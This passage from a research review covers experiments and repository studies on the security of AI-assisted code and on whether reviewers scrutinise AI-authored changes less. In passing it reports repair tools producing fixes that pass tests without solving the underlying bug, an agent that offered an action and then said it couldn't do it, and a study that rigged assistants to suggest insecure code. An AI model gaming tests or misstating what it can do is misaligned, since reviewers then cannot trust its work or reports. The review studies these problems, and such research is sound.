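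None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For instance, none checked that the server's certificate matched its name, which would stop an attacker from impersonating the server. Developers disagreed that they had solved the task securely in 3 of 44 cases with Copilot and 8 of 44 without it, but the difference was not significant. Because every program was insecure, the study could hardly have detected a modest effect on overall security. It does show that professionals can be badly overconfident even when they work without an AI assistant.

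Copilot fixed many of these flaws when asked. Mousavi and colleagues reopened 38 of the chats and asked it to improve the code according to security best practice. It corrected 13 of the 14 insecure protocol settings and 42% of the missing name checks, but did not fix several flaws in the Gmail program. Although the developers knew the researchers would assess security, only two of the 44 had deliberately mentioned it in their prompts.

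A larger experiment, reported in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), gave similar results. In it, 159 developers built part of a web application with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. The researchers scored the working programs out of five for security, and the developers rated the security of their own code on a seven-point scale.

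| Group | Security score (out of 5) | Own rating of security (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.81 | 5.23 |
| Free Gemini | 2.07 | 5.41 |
| Paid Gemini | 2.26 | 5.48 |

The differences in security favoured Gemini but were not statistically significant. The clearest was in password storage, which 40% of the developers without AI got wrong, compared with about 19% of those with it. Around 95% in every group left the application open to forged requests from other websites. Jost and colleagues excluded 30 people who hadn't kept to their assigned tools, more from the free group than from the others, so the groups may have been slightly less comparable than when they were first assigned.

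Instructions to write secure code seem to matter more than whether people use AI. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, asked 80 freelancers to write code for storing passwords. Telling them to do it securely significantly improved the results, and telling them to use AI as well did not weaken the effect. Those who received both instructions did better than participants who didn't use AI, but that comparison is less reliable because some participants had chosen for themselves whether to use it.

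Developers' statements about checking code are a poor guide to what they do. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study based on interviews and coding sessions with 14 engineers, found that most did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code. Typical trust ratings were between 4 and 7 out of 10. Yet none of the engineers mentioned security in their first prompts, and only two noticed security problems that the task had not pointed out.

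There seems to be no comparable controlled experiment with the coding agents of 2026, which can plan, write and test a large change with little supervision. Studies of agents have mostly measured only the code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the agent-written code that worked correctly, with no person checking it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined applications that people had built largely by instructing an agent, and found at least one vulnerability in 91% of those in public use. Without equivalent human-written programs for comparison, these rates don't show that agents are worse than people, since none of the professionals in the Copilot study wrote a fully secure program on their own either.

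### Weaker suggestions or weaker checking?

An assistant can lead to less secure code by making worse suggestions than the person's own first draft, or by making the person check less carefully. A simple calculation shows why the final programs cannot separate the two. If each draft has at most one flaw, then

flawed final answers = flawed drafts × (1 − catch rate)

The figures below are invented.

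| Situation | Flawed drafts | Catch rate | Flawed final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Worse drafts from the assistant, same checking | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Equally good drafts, weaker checking | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Better drafts, weaker checking | 25% | 20% | 20% |

Perry and colleagues' result could come from either of the situations that end at 30%. The bottom row shows how the newer studies could be misread. If Gemini's drafts were better than the developers' own, the developers could have checked them much less carefully and produced equally secure programs. Finding no difference in security therefore does not show that people check AI-authored code as carefully as their own.

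A study can usefully add a condition in which the assistant works alone. Sandoval and colleagues included a version of this, generating 30 programs with Codex and auditing five, which had 2.02 severe bugs per compiled function. That was about the same as the programs by students with or without the assistant. This might mean the students' checking removed very little, but five programs are a small sample, and the assisted students had written most of their code themselves. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, propose making such comparisons routine, with people alone, AI alone and the two together doing identical tasks under the same conditions. Even then, people working with an AI would write their own prompts, so the AI's drafts would differ from those it produced alone.

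Researchers can measure how well people check an assistant's suggestions more directly by controlling those suggestions. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, built an imitation of ChatGPT that recommended storing passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. Among developers who received a warning about insecure recommendations, 32% accepted the weak code anyway, often with confidence. They all got the same bad advice, so its quality cannot explain why only some accepted it, but differences in their knowledge of password storage could.

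How an assistant presents its code may also matter. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), 30 professional developers worked with a chat-style tool, a code-completion tool or no tool. The researchers had rigged the tools to suggest insecure code, and developers with the chat-style tool were the most likely to use that code. *HiLDe* (2025) isolates the effect of the interface better because it compares two assistants that run on the same model. Only one of them highlights where the model was uncertain and offers alternatives there.

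None of these designs can show whether people check code less carefully because an AI wrote it. That would take an experiment in which two groups reviewed the same mix of correct and flawed drafts, with one group told that an AI had written them and the other told that a colleague had.

The experiments would need one more change to apply to code review, because all their participants were authors. A reviewer has less invested in the code and may find it easier to criticise, but also knows less about what it should do. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, show that researchers can separate the two roles. In their experiment, one group of developers extended a web application with or without AI, and a different group then built on the results without AI. The second group worked about as quickly and as well on either kind of code. The experiment tested how easy the code was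 to change, but the same design would work for review if researchers planted security flaws and asked the second group to find them.

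## Does being told that an AI wrote the code change how people review it?

At least seven experiments have shown programmers the same code but told them different things about who or what wrote it. None found that an AI label made people more likely to accept faulty code. However, only two checked decisions to accept or reject code against a known right answer, and one of those had just ten participants.

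In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) applies research on automation bias to code review, citing findings on commission and omission errors and urging reviewers of AI-generated code to be more vigilant. If AI authorship itself leads to commission errors, reviewers would approve a faulty function more often when they believe an AI wrote it than when they believe a colleague did. The opposite is also plausible, because 64.9% of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human-authored ones.

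### Patches from automated repair tools

The two earliest experiments date from 2020, before programmers had assistants based on large language models. In both, the machine author was an automated repair tool, which searches for an edit that fixes a bug, usually by trying to make a failing test pass.

In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 37 computer science students as they reviewed 60 small pull requests from real C and C++ projects. For five seconds before each one, the students saw its supposed author, shown as a photograph of a man or woman or as a computer avatar. They then had 25 seconds to accept or reject the change, which was typically two or three lines long. Two groups of students saw the same changes attributed to different authors.

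The 36 students who completed the scan accepted 78.0% of the changes labelled as a machine's, 79.7% of those labelled as a man's and 84.4% of those labelled as a woman's. The three rates differed significantly, and Huang and colleagues concluded that people are less likely to accept machines' pull requests. But most of the gap comes from the high acceptance of changes labelled as a woman's. The difference between the machine and the man is only 1.65 percentage points. With about 574 reviews under each label, its standard error is

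√[(0.780 × 0.220 + 0.797 × 0.203) / 574] ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 6 points lower acceptance for the machine to 3 points higher. (This treats the reviews as independent, which is only approximately right because each student made many of them.) The students also spent the same average time, 21.7 seconds, on changes by machines and by men. Compared with a male programmer, then, the machine label made no clear difference.

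The students acknowledged a bias against machines but not one based on gender, even though gender had a larger effect on what they accepted.

Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, asked ten students to review six bug fixes to jFreeChart, a large Java library for drawing charts. The students had up to ten minutes for each fix and could read the whole code base. The researchers attributed three of the fixes to a repair tool called jGenProg and three to a programmer called David Gilbert, regardless of their real source.

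The students accepted 60% of the fixes labeled as machine-written and 52% of those labeled as human-written. They judged 65% of the machine-labeled fixes correctly and 60% of the human-labeled ones, and took almost exactly the same time under both labels. None of these differences was significant. But with about 30 decisions under each label, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 25 percentage points, so the study could have detected only a very large effect.

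Bertram and colleagues did report a difference in where students looked. The students spent more time on the relevant code when the fix was labelled as human-written, and more on the tests when it was labelled as machine-written. Focusing on the tests could be sensible, because repair tools often produce fixes that pass the available tests without solving the underlying problem, and a reviewer may want to know how much the tests cover. It could also mean that the students relied on the tests instead of reading the fix, and the accuracy figures are too imprecise to show which explanation is right. The evidence for the difference is also weak, because the paper reports F(1, 5) = 2.149 with p < 0.05 for the overall shift in attention, but that statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.2.

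### Disclosing the use of a language model

Tang and colleagues (2024) asked 28 students to check and repair code from a language model, with or without telling them where it came from. According to Rahman and colleagues, telling the students increased some kinds of checking and improved their performance. Jarmak notes that it also increased their mental workload, and that the experiment took place in a laboratory and used short code fragments.

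This is the opposite of what you would expect from automation bias, and it is the only one of these experiments in which a label seems to have led to better work. But repairing code is different from deciding whether to approve it, because people repairing code already expect to find something wrong, and knowing the source may help them decide where to look. Someone reviewing a pull request that passes all its tests might not expect to find anything wrong.

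Disclosing AI use can also affect how reviewers judge the author. Gai, Hou and Tu (2025) ran an experiment at a large Chinese technology company in which engineers evaluated code, sometimes with a disclosure that its author had used AI. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the engineers rated authors who had used AI 9% less competent, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation (d = −0.31). The penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves (d = −0.46), and was close to zero among those who had (d = −0.02).

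Reviewers may rate a colleague as less competent for using AI and still skim the code. One would expect reviewers who distrust the author to read more closely, but Gai and colleagues' competence ratings don't show whether they did.

### Accepting wrong revisions

The most direct test of over-acceptance uses a feature of platforms such as GitHub that lets people attach a proposed revision to a review comment for others to accept or reject with one click. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes that included one of these proposals. They varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the proposal supposedly came from a person or an AI, and they accounted for whether the proposal was correct. Unlike the experiments on pilots and doctors, this one included a group that was told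 the same wrong advice came from a person.

The authorship label had no statistically supported effect on people's decisions, but people accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex.

#### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

The answer depends on how many people judged a wrong revision under each label. The paper's abstract gives only the total, so the calculation below assumes that Singh and colleagues divided the 385 participants evenly among the eight combinations of label, complexity and correctness, with about 48 people in each. If n people see each label and about half of them accept the revision, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the labels is

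1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n)

which gives these figures:

| Decisions compared | People under each label | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All revisions, correct and wrong | about 192 | ±10 points |
| Wrong revisions only | about 96 | ±14 points |
| Wrong revisions to complex code | about 48 | ±20 points |

The second row matters most for automation bias. The lack of significance alone rules out only a true difference of more than about 28 percentage points in how often people accepted wrong revisions under the two labels. The observed difference could have been almost 14 points without reaching significance, and the interval around it would then have stretched to nearly 28. If the observed rates were identical, the experiment would rule out a true difference of more than about 14 points.

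If people accepted 40% of wrong revisions from a colleague and 50% of the same revisions from an AI, the difference would be serious in practice, but under these assumptions the experiment would have had less than a 30% chance of detecting it. The margins would be somewhat narrower if acceptance was far from 50%, if more than half the participants judged wrong revisions, or if the statistical model explained some of the variation between people.

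Singh and colleagues also found no statistically supported evidence that the label changed the effect of complexity, and they describe any differences as preliminary. On the same assumptions, the margin of error for that comparison is about ±28 points, so the experiment could have missed a label effect that was considerably larger for complex code than for simpler code.

#### Why complexity matters

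Singh and colleagues had predicted that complex code would increase people's mental load and uncertainty, making them more likely to rely on simple rules and whatever suggestion was at hand. The result fits that prediction, but it also fits the explanation that faults are harder to see in complex code. In signal-detection terms, people need more doubt before they reject a revision under the first explanation, and have lower sensitivity under the second.

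Measuring how often people reject correct revisions would help distinguish the two, because people who had simply become readier to accept revisions would reject fewer correct ones. In either case, the problem also applies to code written by people. A reviewer who approves a faulty 500-line change by an AI may do so because the change is complex rather than because an AI wrote it.

### Human code with an AI label

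*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to study how professionals read code they think a language model wrote. The 32 participants worked at 20 software organisations and had an average of seven years of experience. They each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. To ensure that people had written the code, the researchers adapted it from versions of two popular open-source projects that predated ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. They then planted faults in every file.

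In two of the four files, a highlighted comment attributed one or two passages to CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool. The comment also gave a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Some participants saw the same passages with the label and others saw them without it.

People spent an estimated 39% longer looking at passages that had the label (95% interval roughly 9% to 75%), but the effect varied a lot between passages. It was negligible for very short or simple ones. For six lines of fairly complex code, people spent an extra 5 seconds on top of about 15. For the most demanding passage, which was 25 lines long, they spent an extra 15 seconds, or 60% more.

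One participant, a game developer, explained why complexity might matter. If a person had written strangely complex code, the developer would assume that "there's probably a reason behind it", but the same code from an AI would just look strange. If this explanation is right, people give human authors the benefit of the doubt but withhold it when told that an AI wrote the code.

#### More time but similar thoroughness?

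Khojah and colleagues concluded that people spent more time without being more thorough. They measured thoroughness by how far the eye jumps between the points where it rests. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest scanning. The label hardly changed the average jump length (estimated effect 0.01 on a logarithmic scale, interval −0.07 to 0.10).

The length of eye jumps is weak evidence of how thoroughly someone reviewed the code. Someone who reads a function three times makes jumps of about the same length as someone who reads it once, but has presumably checked it more thoroughly. Researchers also interpret jump length differently. Bertram and colleagues expected distrust to produce shorter jumps because people would search less efficiently, while Huang and colleagues took longer jumps as a sign that something meaningful had drawn the eye from a distance.

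Khojah and colleagues chose not to count how many of the planted faults participants found, though that would have been the simplest way to find out whether the extra time helped. They also told participants that nobody would assess their performance. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked at buggy code for longer also found more bugs, but this was a correlation, and people may look longer at a bug because they have already noticed it.

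Some of the extra reading time may have come from having useful information about what the code was meant to do, rather than from suspicion. Only the labelled code came with a prompt, and fourteen participants used it in their reviews, either as a requirement to check the code against or as documentation. An AI label without a prompt might therefore have had a smaller effect.

The interviews also suggest that people looked for different things. Twenty participants said they applied the same criteria to all the code, and 12 said they changed their criteria for labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect sound logic and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. One test manager trusted AI-written code more than human-written code and claimed not to pay it much attention, but spent longer on the labelled passages. A reviewer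 like this could spend longer on AI-authored code and yet be more likely to miss a logical error in it.

### AI use and seniority at Microsoft

Butler and colleagues tested whether the penalty that Gai and colleagues found in China would appear where almost everyone uses AI. In October and November 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed four pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. Almost 98% of the engineers used AI to generate code at least occasionally, and 81% used it for code review.

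The code supposedly came from four fictional authors, two Level 1 Engineers (a junior title) and two Principal Engineers. At each level, the message accompanying one author's code ended with "AI was used to assist with code generation," and the message accompanying the other's ended with "No AI was used in generating the code." The researchers assigned these statements and the pieces of code at random. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs.

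Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on any of the ratings or on the number of comments. The estimated effect on a combined scale for the author's competence, where one unit is roughly a standard deviation, was −0.034 (95% interval −0.130 to +0.061). Butler and colleagues calculate that Gai and colleagues' penalty would be about −0.28 on this scale, well outside the interval. The estimated effect on ratings of the code itself, for the three pieces with planted bugs, was +0.019 (p = 0.734), which implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.09 to +0.13.

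The author's seniority did matter. Reviewers rated authors with the senior title 0.178 units higher for competence and their code 0.148 units higher, although the code was the same. They considered code from junior authors lower in quality, less readable and less secure. Senior and junior reviewers showed this bias about equally. However, the title did not affect how many comments reviewers left, which is a simple measure of their effort.

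The seniority result shows that the experiment could detect the effect of a label, which makes the lack of an effect from the AI disclosure more convincing. But the author's title was more prominent than the AI disclosure. The title appeared with a name and photograph in a header that stayed on the screen, while the disclosure was one sentence in the message.

Butler and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had noticed the disclosure. Some clearly had. Among the reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 with the disclosure mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 without it. But the share who noticed is unknown, since people can read a disclosure without commenting on it.

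If some people overlooked the disclosure, the average effect would understate its effect on those who read it. Suppose a share s noticed, and the disclosure had no effect on the rest. Then

effect on those who noticed = average effect / s

The lower end of the interval, −0.130, becomes about −0.28 when divided by 0.46. So if fewer than about 46% of the reviewers noticed the disclosure, the experiment could not exclude a penalty as large as Gai and colleagues' among those who did.

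Another reason to be careful about applying these results to vigilance is that people may not try very hard when the code is fictional and nobody will run it. Some participants at first left no comments even on code with planted bugs, and Butler and colleagues then began requiring at least one comment per review. If participants were already skimming everything, a label was unlikely to make them skim much more.

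### What the experiments measured

The results look inconsistent partly because the studies measured different things. The last column of the table shows whether each study compared people's work with a known correct answer.

| Experiment | Participants | Main measures | Effect of the machine or AI label | Right answer known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 37 students | Acceptance, time | 1.7 points lower acceptance than for a man, 6.3 points lower than for a woman | No |
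| Bertram and colleagues | 10 students | Gaze, acceptance, accuracy | More attention to tests, no clear change in decisions | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | 28 students | Checking, repair | More searching, better performance | Yes, for repairs |
| Gai and colleagues | Engineers at a Chinese company | Ratings of the author | 9% lower competence, almost no change among AI users | No |
| Singh and colleagues | 385 developers | Acceptance of correct and wrong revisions | None detected | Yes |
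| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | Gaze, interviews | Up to 60% more time, similar eye jumps | No |
| Butler and colleagues | 447 engineers | Ratings, comments | None detected | No |

The largest experiment measured ratings, which are only loosely related to catching errors. Acceptance rates are more relevant but can mislead if they combine good and bad code, because a lower rate could mean that reviewers caught more faults or just that they rejected more good code.

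The label also meant different things in different studies. Huang and colleagues' students thought that a machine had produced the whole change, whereas Butler and colleagues named a human author who had used AI as a tool and remained responsible for the code. This difference may matter because Schilke and Reimann (2025), cited by Butler and colleagues, argue that people trust someone who discloses using AI less than they trust an autonomous AI doing the same task.

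A label can also imply expertise that the author lacks. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci, who studied patches from automated repair tools, suggested that knowing a patch came from a specialised security tool might influence reviewers, although such a tool is not necessarily more accurate than a general one. None of the seven experiments presented an entire pull request as the work of a current coding agent.

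### Why the results differ

The best signs that an AI label makes people warier are that students in Tang and colleagues' experiment searched more and practitioners in Khojah and colleagues' experiment looked for longer. Both experiments were small. One involved repairing code, and the other used a label that included extra information. Neither showed that people approved fewer faulty changes, but both results are some evidence against the idea that people relax as soon as they learn that an AI wrote something.

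Butler and colleagues argue that reviewers stop penalising AI use once it becomes normal. Their result and the lack of a penalty among AI users in China both fit this explanation. But nobody randomly assigned engineers to adopt AI, and those who adopt it early may already have thought well of it. The Microsoft sample included only about ten people who never used AI to write code, too few for a useful comparison. The two experiments also differed in country, company and the way they disclosed AI use, any of which could have contributed.

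Even if the explanation is right, it is more about stigma than about how carefully people review code. Engineers who use AI every day may no longer think less of colleagues who do the same. They may also have learned which mistakes the tools make and check for them, or have seen the tools produce so much working code that checking seems unnecessary. Ratings would be similar in all three cases.

According to the attentional account of complacency, people check less after long experience with a system that rarely fails. A single session is a poor test of this. Khojah and colleagues invented a tool so that experience with real ones would not affect the results, and Butler and colleagues' participants saw only two pieces of code with an AI label. Participants in such experiments have general opinions about AI, but no experience of the particular author's code being reliable.

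An average can also hide opposite effects. If an AI label makes half the reviewers more suspicious of the logic and the other half less suspicious, the overall rate may not change. Khojah and colleagues' interviews suggest this could happen. An experiment could test this by measuring reviewers' trust in AI beforehand and comparing the label's effect on those with high and low trust.

### Does AI authorship make reviewers less vigilant?

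The evidence suggests that the label alone does not have a very large effect. If people routinely stopped checking code when told that an AI wrote it, they would probably have spent less time on it, and Singh and colleagues would probably have found a big increase in wrong acceptances. The label could still have a moderate effect in either direction.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) shows that such an effect can occur outside software. Education experts were given identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI, and could revise the score. When the score was too harsh, their revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating with the AI label than with the human one. When it was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Marking is a different task from code review,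 and the experts saw an AI's judgement of someone else's work rather than the AI's own work. But the result suggests that researchers should plant several kinds of fault in code, because a label might affect how people deal with only some of them.

People's beliefs about a human author also affect how they review code. Some of Khojah and colleagues' participants said they checked changes from familiar or senior colleagues less thoroughly, and the engineers at Microsoft rated the same code more highly when it was attributed to someone with a senior title. Reviewers might therefore check an AI's code more carefully than a principal engineer's but less carefully than a new recruit's, which a single comparison between "AI" and "human" authors would not show.

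These experiments also change only what reviewers believe about who wrote the code. They keep the amount of code, how often it is wrong and how polished it looks the same. Differences in any of these could lead people to miss more errors in AI-written code, even if the label had no effect. Showing the label might prompt some extra checking, but as Jarmak points out, a label doesn't verify the code or establish that it is defective.

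A convincing test of the label would need many more decisions about faulty code. To reduce the margin of error on the difference in acceptance to ±5 percentage points, researchers would need about 770 reviewers under each label, each judging one faulty change. A margin of ±10 points would require about 190 under each label. Researchers would need fewer people if each reviewer judged several faulty changes under both labels. They would also need to include correct changes, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything labelled as AI-written would appear to be very good at detecting faults.

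## How do reviewers treat AI-authored changes in real projects?

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-authored pull requests than with human-authored ones, but GitHub records don't clearly show this. In projects that receive both, people comment on about 30% of each. Comments are a poor measure of scrutiny, though, and none of the studies below counted how many faults reviewers missed.

### What reviewers say they do

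Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking them matching questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. Of the respondents, 78% said they had reviewed at least ten AI-authored requests. Initially, 64.9% trusted AI-authored requests less than human-authored ones, 24.3% trusted both equally, and 10.9% trusted AI-authored ones more. Most (61.1%) said they required more evidence before approving AI-authored work.

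| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Block approval if doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Partly rewrite difficult code to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
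| Stop reviewing because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The two answers about doubt concern a part of the change that is probably correct but that the reviewer cannot verify in time. Respondents reported using about as many methods to check difficult AI-authored code as human-authored code, an average of 2.9 compared with 3.0. For the AI-authored code, they relied less on the author's reasoning and more on running or inspecting tests.

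The survey's format may have exaggerated these differences. Both versions of each question appeared on the same page, with the one about human-authored changes always first, which encourages contrasting answers. Respondents may also have pictured different changes, such as a small fix by a trusted colleague and a sprawling one by an agent. People's reports of their own checking are also unreliable, as shown by the pilots who "remembered" absent cues. Still, about half the respondents gave the same main reason for approving both kinds of request, so they were not simply giving the stricter answer every time.

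### Who bears the cost of review?

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further answers from what appear to be the same 239 people, since the details of the two samples match exactly. It therefore adds detail but is not independent confirmation. Of the respondents, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects.

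Respondents also considered eight types of change that had passed the automatic tests. For every type, they were less willing to accept the change without further explanation if an AI had written it than if a person had. The largest difference was for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does: 52.3% would accept it unexplained from a person and 19.7% from an AI. Few would accept security-sensitive code unexplained from either a person (8.4%) or an AI (5.4%).

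Many respondents objected to how AI divides the work between authors and reviewers. Of 128 usable answers about differences in effort, 43% described authors leaving the debugging and checking to reviewers. One person complained of a tool that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". In 57% of the answers, people said they put more effort into a review when the contributor had visibly tried.

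About half of the reviewers also said they were more likely to postpone or skip AI-authored requests that were very large and not clearly broken down, and 13.4% said they now review AI-authored requests last. This makes the GitHub records harder to interpret, because a request that a reviewer put off out of distrust can look the same as one that nobody bothered to check.

### How many agent-authored changes get a human review?

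*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews only from AI agents, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

These figures suggest neglect, but they include no human-authored requests for comparison. Duma and colleagues supplied that comparison for the repositories where their data covered both kinds of author:

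| | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI agents | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| A person took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In these repositories, people were almost equally likely to take part in agent-authored and human-authored pull requests. Subtracting these repositories from the full set shows that people took part in only about 10% of agent-authored pull requests elsewhere. Participation therefore varied much more with the repository than with whether an agent or a human wrote the change. One possible reason is that many of the other projects have a single developer who supervises the agent outside the pull request, but the data cannot confirm this.

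People's comments differed between agent-authored and human-authored requests. In the shared repositories, 25.9% of human comments on agent-authored requests were commands to an AI agent, compared with 1.6% on human-authored ones. Excluding these commands and messages to other automatic tools, there were on average 1.4 human comments per agent-authored request and 2.4 per human-authored request, among requests in which a person took part.

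Some of this gap, which looks like less scrutiny, comes from how Duma and colleagues sorted the comments. Their software counted a comment as a command if an agent's name appeared near a verb such as "fix" or "update". If a reviewer notices a missing check and tells Copilot to fix it, that is counted as a command, while the same request to a colleague is counted as human review, even though the reviewer may have read the code just as carefully.

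#### Silent approvals

A reviewer on GitHub can approve a change without writing anything. Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed because they couldn't tell whether anyone had read it. Under this rule, a change counts as unreviewed even if a maintainer runs the code for an hour, finds nothing wrong and merges it without comment, but a glance and an "LGTM" (looks good to me) are enough for it to count as reviewed.

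Reviewers may be more likely to check code without commenting when an AI wrote it. Rahman and colleagues asked people to rank eight review activities by how much time they took, with a lower number meaning more time. For AI-authored requests, running the code moved from an average rank of 6.0 to 4.9, while writing feedback moved from 5.3 to 6.1. If those answers are accurate, reviewers could be checking AI-authored code at least as thoroughly while leaving fewer comments.

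### Why are conversations about AI-generated code longer?

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) seem to have found that reviewers pay more attention to code when an AI agent wrote it. They collected 278,790 review conversations, each attached to particular lines of code, from 300 open-source projects. Conversations that a person started were 11.8% longer when the code was written by an AI agent than when it was written by a human. The comparison used 6,519 conversations about agent-authored code and 116,874 about human-authored code.

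This is compatible with many agent-authored requests getting no human review, because

comments per pull request = conversations per pull request × comments per conversation

and Zhong and colleagues' result concerns only the last term. Their data leave out every request on which nobody commented on a specific line. If reviewers started 11% fewer conversations about agent-authored requests, that alone would cancel out the extra length.

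The extra length is also small. Conversations about human-authored code averaged 1.76 comments, so an 11.8% increase is about one extra comment in every five conversations. The count includes the agent's own replies, and some exchanges were longer because the agent was unhelpful. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to create a separate pull request and then said it couldn't, which annoyed the reviewer.

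The content of the comments differed more than their number. Reviewers opened 31% of conversations about human-authored code by asking a question to understand the change, but only 17% of those about agent-authored code. They may have been less curious about the agent's code or seen little point in asking an agent what it had intended.

Zhong and colleagues identified authors by the account that opened the pull request. If a developer submitted AI-written code under their own name, it counted as human-written, so the real difference between human and AI code could be larger or smaller than the one they measured.

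### How size, task and repository distort the comparison

Agents and people may receive different amounts of review because they do different work. In an invented example, reviewers comment on 20% of documentation changes and 60% of new features, whoever wrote them. If 80% of an agent's pull requests are documentation and 20% are features, reviewers comment on 28% of them. If a colleague's pull requests are 40% documentation and 60% features, reviewers comment on 44%. The colleague appears to get more scrutiny even though reviewers ignore authorship.

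Size can distort the comparison in the same way, since a change of 1,000 lines gives reviewers more to comment on than a change of ten. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies disagree about whether agents' pull requests are larger or smaller than people's. Duma and colleagues compared agents' and people's pull requests from the same set of repositories but did not adjust for size or complexity. They also pooled the requests across repositories, so repositories with many agent-authored requests could dominate the results for agents.

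Researchers must also decide who counts as a reviewer. In Agarwal and colleagues' own GitHub data, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-authored pull requests, and the comparable figure for human-authored pull requests was 21.5%. Researchers can treat that developer as an independent reviewer of the agent's work or as an author approving their own. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice determined whether agent-authored pull requests received more or less independent review than human-authored ones.

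### Does scrutiny decline with experience?

According to the attentional account of complacency, people should check less as they get used to a reliable author. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-authored pull requests. The reviews covered about seven months of 2025.

Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the share that were approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The approval rate for human-authored requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. In January, the approval rate for agent-authored requests was 7 points lower than for human-authored ones, as the survey answers would suggest, but by June it was about 10 points higher.

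Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). But better code would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds fewer problems has less to write and more reason to approve. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. Regular reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer instructions.

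They used a statistical model to try to separate the effects of experience and the passage of time. The estimated effect of experience was larger, but the two are difficult to separate because each reviewer gains experience over time. The rise was clear for only one of the four agents they analysed separately, GitHub Copilot.

Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that human review of agents' work became more common. By early 2026, the share of merged agent-authored pull requests with no human review had fallen from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the rate of about 14% for human-authored ones. Both trends could be real, because projects may have started reviewing more of the agents' changes while regular reviewers wrote less about each one.

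We can't tell from either trend how the catch rate changed. Even if it fell, reviewers might not have come to trust AI more, because people also miss a larger share of faults when faults become rarer.

### Volume, fatigue and lost design rationale

Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads to find out why review might be changing. A language model labelled the passages, and the researchers then identified by hand the causes and effects the writers described. Their findings are hypotheses, because the writers include vendors and vocal early adopters, and nobody observed their reviews.

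The writers most often start by saying that AI produces code faster than people can review it. Reviewers can respond by giving each change less attention or by spending more of the day on review. Spending more time protects quality for a while, but many writers find it exhausting. One reported feeling more drained after a few hours of reading AI-generated code than after writing code for twice as long.

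Another complaint is that AI-generated code arrives without a design rationale. A human colleague can usually explain why they chose one approach over another, but with AI, one of Rahman and colleagues' respondents said, "there's no author intent to appeal to". The reviewer has to work out what the change was meant to do before judging whether it does it. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this can become a vicious circle, because people who review superficially learn less about the code base and find the next change harder to judge.

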